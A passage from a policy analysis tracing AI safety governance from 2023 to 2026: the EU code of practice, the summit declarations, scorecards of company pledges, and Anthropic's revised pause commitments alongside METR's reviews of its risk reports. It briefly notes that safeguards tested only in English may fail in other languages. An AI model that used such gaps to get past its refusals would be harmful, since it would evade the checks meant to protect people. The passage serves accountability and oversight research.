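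The rules for evaluations are unusually specific. Evaluators should have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide what the model can do. They need enough computing power and staff, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Companies may not store or analyse what outside evaluators type into a model unless the evaluators give permission. The British government had also wanted this protection when it negotiated access in 2023.

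Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office by fixed deadlines.

| Incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

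The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Under the second draft, companies only had to report "without undue delay". The rule on stolen weights is much stricter than the one in California's SB 53, because it applies even if nobody is hurt.

The word "appropriate" gave governments a lot of freedom in the Bletchley Declaration. In the code, Samwald and colleagues define it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, using methods at least as good as accepted best practice. Companies can still argue about what is suitable, but they can't use the word to justify doing nothing.

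The chapter defines best practice by what developers of these models accept as working best, so the standard may be low if they all test poorly. It partly guards against this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. An official enforcing that higher standard will need to know the research as well as the companies do.

### Who signed, and what the others owe

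Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the code's treatment of copyright.

Meta had signed both the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce. Its refusal to sign the code suggests that it expected the code to burden it, which is weak evidence that the code has some depth. The evidence is weak because a company may also refuse to sign a text that is badly written, or refuse publicly in the hope of helping to change the law.

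Letting companies sign individual chapters is another way to broaden an agreement. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it made no commitment under the code on transparency or copyright. If it had been forced to accept the whole code or none of it, it might have signed nothing, and the safety chapter would have lost a frontier developer. Unlike the concessions made in drafting, this one did not weaken the text for other companies.

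Meta and xAI still owe everything that the Act itself requires.

| Duty under the Act | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Document models and have a copyright policy | Must show compliance by its own means | Must show compliance by its own means |
| Evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | Must show compliance by its own means | Can rely on the safety chapter |

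Companies that refused the code avoid its detailed commitments. Meta, for example, has not promised to use outside evaluators and could argue that its own tests satisfy the Act. The AI Office could answer that most of the industry regards outside evaluation as necessary for a new frontier model. The code may therefore affect even the companies that refused it, by showing what a careful developer can do. How much it affects them depends on the AI Office and eventually on the courts.

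### Enforcement from August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The delay for older models matters less because developers replace their leading models so often.

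The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the main difference between the code and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. They make the code more like the American nuclear industry's scheme, which a regulator also backed.

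Suppose a signatory's tests put a model's risk above the limit in the company's own framework, and it releases the model anyway. Under the Seoul commitments, outsiders might never have learned of the results. The code requires the company to give the AI Office both the framework and a report on the model, so officials can compare them and ask whether the company has failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risks. A company that set its limit too high would be harder to challenge, because officials would have to show that its justification was inadequate.

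These powers also make some of the earlier concessions less serious. A company has a reason to follow even vague wording if a regulator may later disagree with its interpretation. But the powers do not restore the public reports, and they are of limited use against a harm that happens before officials read the company's assessment.

The Commission has also used successive drafts to develop a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. The AI Act requires developers to make such content detectable by machines and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The second draft of the marking code was softer than the first. The Act's duties still apply, but the softer wording gives companies more say over how reliable the marks must be, much as the general-purpose code lets each developer set its own limit on risk.

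## 2025 to 2026: the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to prepare proposals on when an AI model becomes too dangerous, for discussion at the next summit. France held that summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The resulting Paris statement (a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026) contains no such proposals.

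France had planned a different kind of summit, and in a note to other EU governments it stressed AI's "huge" opportunities for growth, health and education (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). The summit's five topics were AI for the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

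The Paris summit was also much larger. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thought the larger attendance made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment.

### From "clear monitoring" to "note"

*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes an early draft of the statement in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement, they only "note" those commitments. Negotiators also dropped mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

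A draft from December 2024 was more ambitious about institutions. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reported that it envisaged a new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the OECD and the safety institutes. Two later versions are public in full. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of 30 January, and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the text that EU governments received on 7 February. The last column of the table follows the final text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website.

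| Subject | Early drafts | 30 January | 7 February | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments from earlier summits | "Clear monitoring" of progress | "Note" them | "Note" them | "Note" them |
| Network of safety institutes | Included | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Global governance | A new forum | "Take notes of efforts and discussions" in existing forums | "Worked towards a mapping" of existing governance | "Take notes of efforts and discussions" in existing forums |

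eTrade for all, a trade and development website, explained in an article welcoming the Paris statement that to "note" something in diplomatic language is close to ignoring it. Noting a promise only acknowledges that somebody made it, whereas a government that promises to monitor progress can later be asked what it found.

The lost promise was modest. The sentence Hersey quotes does not name anyone to do the monitoring, set a date for a report or define progress. But it would have given journalists and campaigners a reason to ask for a report at the next summit.

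The loss of the safety institutes mattered less in practice, because countries kept working on the institutes' network in Paris. In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU had said they wanted to build this network and that their cooperation might include monitoring safety incidents, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In Paris, a separate "Trust in AI" track covered the network, the international scientific report and the companies' Seoul commitments, according to the department's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

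The main change was the loss of the promise of monitoring, which had gone from the drafts by 30 January, nearly two weeks before the American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke at the summit. EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the negotiators revised the text after receiving their comments. Any of those governments could have asked for the weaker wording, as could countries outside the EU or the French organisers.

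The text for EU governments days before the summit included the sentence about mapping, but the final statement returned to the vaguer governance wording of 30 January. The sentence probably referred to a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, which had met for seven months to look for points of consensus and chart what AI governance needed. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes its work.

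Dropping the new forum may have been a correction, because it might have duplicated existing work. In the final statement, governments said they wanted to avoid such duplication and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

### Why the weaker text did not win over Washington or London

According to ThePrint, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union supported the Paris statement when the organisers released it. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

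A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The statement covered only civil uses of AI, which may explain part of the complaint, but civilian models can also threaten national security. The Seoul ministers had discussed models that might help people make biological weapons, a subject the Paris statement does not mention.

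The United States objected to what remained in the statement. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His remarks do not fully explain the refusal to sign, because the statement would not have regulated anything.

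Removing the promise of monitoring addressed neither government's objection. Suppose country A will sign only if the text includes a duty to monitor safety promises, and country B will sign only if it leaves out the United Nations. If the host deletes the monitoring and keeps the UN, both countries refuse. Underdal's law describes negotiations over how strict a single measure should be, but a summit statement covers many subjects, and the least willing party may differ for each.

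The organisers had some warning. When the January draft leaked, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing something similar would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that if it refused, Britain should consider refusing too. The organisers kept the language on inclusion and sustainability. They may have valued it more than an American signature, or feared that removing it would lose them other countries' support.

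Bradley's advice suggests another possible motive for Britain. A British minister, Alex Norris, denied that his government had refused to sign in order to side with the United States, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Britain's stated concern about national security fits its next step, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The concern fits less well with its decision a year later to endorse the New Delhi declaration, which offers even less on global governance and national security. Britain may have lowered its expectations by then, or the American endorsement may have mattered more than Britain's stated objections.

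### The New Delhi text before and after 10 February

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The draft declaration that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February is almost identical to the final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The drafters corrected a few slips, such as "complimentarily", and filled in the list of countries. So governments had settled the substance at least nine days before the leaders met. The delay in publishing the declaration gave India time to collect signatures.

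Any important concessions came earlier. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by an advisory firm, says that external pressure seems to have softened some provisions. It notes that the word "inclusivity" does not appear, although it was central to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and that negotiators changed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" to a "Trusted AI Commons".

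Neither "inclusivity" nor "inclusive" appears in the official text. Neither word is in the draft of 10 February, so comparing these versions cannot show that anyone removed them. The names of the summit's working groups are better evidence. One group dealt with "inclusion", according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The corresponding part of the declaration is titled "Access for Social Empowerment", so somebody apparently chose to avoid the word.

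The second report is also well supported. Singh and colleagues write that the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing, evaluating and deploying AI in developing countries. The 10 February draft already called it the Trusted AI Commons, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI".

The purpose changed only slightly with the new name. The declaration describes a platform of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use and adapt. The description no longer mentions testing explicitly, though benchmarks are a way of testing models. A researcher in Kenya who wants to check a medical chatbot could probably use either version. The platform's value will depend on what people contribute to it, and it had not yet opened to the public when DGA Group wrote its report.

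In the declaration, governments "take note" of seven initiatives and documents and "recognize" two others. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. One of the initiatives they note is a charter on spreading access to AI, which only 25 countries and organisations endorsed, according to Singh and colleagues. Most signatories thus acknowledged the charter without endorsing it. The same wording probably helped the EU, which reportedly withheld support from some initiatives because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

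### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two promises.

The first is to analyse how people use the companies' AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. The Indian government hopes to use this evidence to make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry might learn, for instance, that accountants had begun to use AI for a large share of their routine work. It would still need other data to find out whether accounting firms were hiring fewer people. Each company also decides how to group its figures, which could make them hard to compare.

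The second promise is to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. This could make models safer, as well as more useful to people who do not speak English. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison when asked in English might answer the same question in Bengali if its developer never tested it in that language.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published usage data, but to check whether it has "strengthened" its testing, they need to know how much it tested before. The New Delhi commitments, as Nolan describes them, also include nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. If a company tested its safeguards in Bengali and found that they failed, it could release the model anyway and still have kept its promise.

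Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but that the official outcome did not include these subjects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was pleased that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

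### The four summit texts side by side

The table compares the main text from each summit. The word counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but leave out titles, annexes and lists of signatories.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, February 2025 | 88 countries and organisations, 21 February 2026 |
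| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongest verb | "Resolve" to step up cooperation on frontier risks | "Will" include a wide range of parties in discussions | "Will" keep addressing risks to the integrity of information | "Will work to foster" shared understanding |
| Monitoring | Encourages companies to be open about how they monitor dangerous capabilities | None, but an annex suggests monitoring safety incidents | None of earlier promises; observatories will study energy and jobs | None |
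| Next step | Meet again in 2024 | Meet in France | Start a UN dialogue and attend other AI events | Unspecified "concrete actions" |

Some governments joined after the summits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, according to the UK government. Climate Action reported that the Paris statement eventually had 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total for the New Delhi declaration to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia has since joined, bringing the total to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

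Singh and colleagues counted 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to AI safety in the four texts. Their figures are probably higher because they included the word "safe", but the trend is the same. Length does not explain the decline, since the New Delhi declaration is longer than the Seoul one.

Word counts are a better measure of emphasis than of obligation. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement are in the name of the Bletchley summit and the phrase "Trust and Safety". The New Delhi declaration recognises the importance of "security in AI systems", but includes "industry-led voluntary measures" among the ways to achieve it. The verbs are a better guide to what governments committed to. At Bletchley, they resolved to cooperate on frontier risks, while in New Delhi their firmest promise was to work on a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity.

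A text does not necessarily lose content as more countries sign it, though the table might suggest so. The Bletchley declaration has more signatories than the Seoul declaration and more about risk. The Seoul ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed, uses "risk" 22 times, so a large and varied group could agree on a detailed description of AI's dangers in 2024. By 2026 the American government, the host and the host's aims had all changed.

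### Whether wide support is a sign of emptiness

Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thought the breadth of support for the New Delhi declaration counted against it. According to Free Malaysia Today, she told a news agency that American support in particular revealed an "AI-industry approved" agenda, and she called the text another round of generic voluntary promises. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had written in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the summits' original vision of safety "has diluted over time".

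Kak's inference is reasonable but incomplete, because wide support can also come from a shared fear or a good compromise, as the Seoul ministers' statement showed. The New Delhi declaration looks empty because governments with incompatible policies all signed it without changing those policies. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI during the same summit, and the European Commission signed while enforcing its own AI law. The American signature is also weak evidence about the industry's influence, since the declaration contains no requests that companies might have resisted.

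Other observers think much of the world wanted the change of subject. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the move away from safety to many countries' desire to benefit from AI and their fear of being shut out by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit their needs. Singh and colleagues argue that India established development as a legitimate basis for international cooperation on AI, instead of something to discuss once the safety questions are settled. A government whose farmers cannot get AI advice in their own language has good reason to care more about that than about an American laboratory's safety thresholds.

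eTrade for all defended Paris in a similar way, arguing that France had deliberately lowered its ambitions and moved the debate from speculative dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the concentration of market power. The Paris statement mentions all three, but its critics replied that it did little about them either. Transformer pointed out that on energy and work, it only set up observatories to study the problem.

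This defence is harder to apply to New Delhi, because India's government did not simply exchange distant risks for present ones. The New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, gender equality, consumer protection or market concentration, all of which are in the Paris statement. As a result, rights groups lost most of their language, as safety advocates did.

The summit's strongest promises were not about access, which is further reason to doubt that it really turned towards access. Governments recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable, but nobody promised computing power, money or a date. Nolan notes that the declaration avoided the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the capacity to build frontier models. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

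Developing countries may still have gained something from the summit. According to DGA Group, the Indian government expected more than $200 billion in AI and related investment over two years, and the United States announced a $200 million AI package for the Indo-Pacific region. But this money would come from companies and individual governments, not from the declaration. The declaration has no safety duties because the subject had changed, but its promises on access are probably weak mainly because so many different governments had to accept them.

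Wide support may have had some value in itself. Brookings suggested that the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Washington opposes binding rules and new international bodies. A government that still takes part in talks is easier to bring into a later agreement. But the New Delhi declaration does not commit its signatories to negotiate one, whereas the delegates who adopted the weak Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also agreed to aim for a protocol within two years.

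### Testing both summits for dilution

The table applies the three criteria for dilution, used earlier for SB 53, to the main changes at both summits.

| Change | Obligation lost | Made to gain acceptance | Supporters still wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris: no monitoring of earlier commitments | Yes, though a vague one | Possibly | Yes |
| New Delhi: no "inclusive" or similar language | Almost none | Probably | Yes |
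| New Delhi: Safety Commons renamed | Almost none | Probably | Probably |
| New Delhi: no duties on safety | None that India is known to have proposed | No evidence | Yes |

The Paris statement dropped a promise of monitoring. This is the most likely case of dilution, but the motive is uncertain. The organisers may have lost interest in monitoring. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. But trust in AI was one of the summit's five topics, and an early draft contained the promise, so the original plan included following up on Bletchley and Seoul. A concession to a reluctant party is therefore more likely than a change of agenda alone. If it was a concession, the organisers gave up a useful promise and the UK, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, still did not sign.

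The evidence about who benefited is better for New Delhi. The United States reportedly objected in Paris to multilateralism and to language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, does not mention the United Nations, inclusivity or diversity, and it touches on the environment only in a passage on energy and natural resources. These omissions match the American objections closely enough to make a concession likely. They don't prove that American negotiators asked for the changes, and India had its own reasons to want a text about adoption and growth.

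The concession removed few obligations, because a government that calls for "inclusive" AI has not promised to do anything in particular. It may matter more to campaigners, who can quote a declaration back to the governments that signed it. A group asking why a public service excludes disabled people will find less to quote in the New Delhi declaration than in the Paris statement.

The safety duties seem to be missing because the agenda changed. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push to include safety in the declaration, even though one of its working groups had proposed the Safety Commons. The ministers' plan from Seoul to develop proposals on dangerous thresholds is absent from both later texts, with no explanation. Safety advocates who want to revive that plan will first have to persuade Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, to put it on the agenda.

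## 2025 to 2026: checks on whether companies kept their promises

The White House never set up a way to monitor the pledges it collected, and at the Paris summit governments dropped a promise to track progress on the Seoul commitments. University researchers, campaign groups and specialist evaluators have done much of the checking instead, usually using only documents the companies chose to publish.

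### Scores for the White House pledges

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 signatories of the White House pledges, using the 30 yes-or-no indicators they had drawn from the text. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the pledges.

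The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the pledges better.

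Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, but each met only two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats.

MIT Technology Review had found a similar pattern in a less formal check on the first anniversary of the pledges. It asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

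### Why a zero may only mean silence

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had met an indicator. A company that screens its staff and logs every access to its weights but tells nobody would score zero, while one that publishes a page about a much weaker system would get credit. The first company may have good reason to keep quiet, since details of a security system can help a thief. The average of 17 percent therefore doesn't show that eleven companies left their weights unguarded.

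But secrecy is only a partial excuse. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently say something about its security without giving much away.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The signatories averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that make no such models met the indicators automatically. Four of the 30 indicators concern this pledge, so such a company gained 13 percentage points in its overall score without taking any action. Every signatory also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there.

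Even when a company did the work it was scored on, the score doesn't show that the pledge caused it to. All 16 companies published what their models could do, for example, but this also helps them sell the models. Measuring the effect of the pledges would require knowing what the companies did before July 2023, or what similar companies did without signing. King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's programme with non-members, but most of the leading American AI developers had signed the White House pledges, leaving few companies for comparison.

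The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models are the likeliest sign that the pledge changed companies' behaviour. They were the only signatories of the pledge to get credit for sharing information with the government. Even in their case, the pledge was probably one of several reasons for the agreements.

### The Seoul signatories that published no framework

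One of the Seoul commitments is easier to check. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so any company that had published nothing by then broke its promise. In the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 companies that had signed by then. The table sorts the companies named in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by whether they had also signed the White House pledges.

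| Seoul signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that had signed the White House pledges | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | IBM | Inflection |
| Ten that had not | G42, Magic, Naver, xAI | Samsung | 01.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its devices. So eight of the 20 companies had not done what they promised, ten months after the original deadline.

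At least two of the eight still had not published a full framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published none, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Unless one of the other six has published since, the count for late 2026 is still eight.

In Seoul, the host governments could announce a commitment that spanned four regions, but the companies that gave it that breadth did worst at keeping it. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, nor had the only signatory from the European Union. Nine of the 12 published frameworks came from American companies.

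Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta has done so while also releasing open models. Mistral has signed the EU code, but that doesn't fulfil its Seoul promise, because the code requires companies to publish less than they promised there.

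### What the twelve frameworks promise

In December 2025, researchers scored the contents of the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

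The researchers acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. They mainly complained that the wording was too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its promises.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so the thresholds are not binding. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisory group.

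They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the letter grades with caution, but it matters less for findings about what a published policy contains, which anyone can check by reading the policy.

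### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how such a promise can change. Published in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, it set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that the company would need once its models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic wrote that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

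The October 2024 revision retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the rules on testing. For instance, the company would now fully assess a model after up to six months of improvements instead of three. It said the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often rather than thoroughly.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting past a model's safeguards to make biological weapons, which doesn't require theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first applied the level to a model and had to meet it.

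Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It now promises to delay a model only in situations that depend on its competitors.

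| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
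| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In February the company defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which seems the most likely case. In the second row, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them, much as in Underdal's law.

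The clauses do have one advantage over the Seoul commitments, under which a cautious company got nothing from its rivals in return. A competitor that improves its safeguards now has some reason to expect Anthropic to match them. This is the start of the kind of bargain Gilligan described. But Anthropic alone decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information it needs.

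### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

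It also blamed governments' shift towards competitiveness and growth, and thought one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which says the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

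This last argument is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. Since then, it had become less confident that others would follow. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had caused the company to fall behind. It could instead have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit, and readers are better off knowing about the retreat.

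Observers disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's promises were worth much.

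Anthropic's compliance with the Seoul commitments is mixed. Signatories may revise their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, which Anthropic did. But they also promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their threshold. Anthropic's new policy lets it go ahead even when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve such a decision. The policy fits the Seoul promise only if a risk can become tolerable because competitors are also taking it.

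Anthropic later softened this retreat slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it might also pause in other situations, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the competitor clauses do not cover. Anthropic could consider a pause, reject it and still comply with the policy. A firmer improvement is that Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

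This isn't dilution in the sense used for the summit texts, because Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement. The pressure came from competitors rather than negotiating parties, but the result was similar, since an obligation disappeared while many of its supporters still wanted it.

### What METR could see from inside

The scoring studies relied on public documents, but in 2026 METR gained access to some of the non-public information behind them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports. The first review, in March (METR, 2026), was based on an unredacted version.

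The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, the company discussed the danger that AI could speed up AI research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and published only a summary of the results. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on this danger. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on internal tests and monitoring, some of which Anthropic had shown to METR.

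The second report, in August, shows most clearly what inside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

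The difference between "not yet two" and "about two, perhaps more" could matter a great deal, because Anthropic's February policy had set its threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

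METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

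METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

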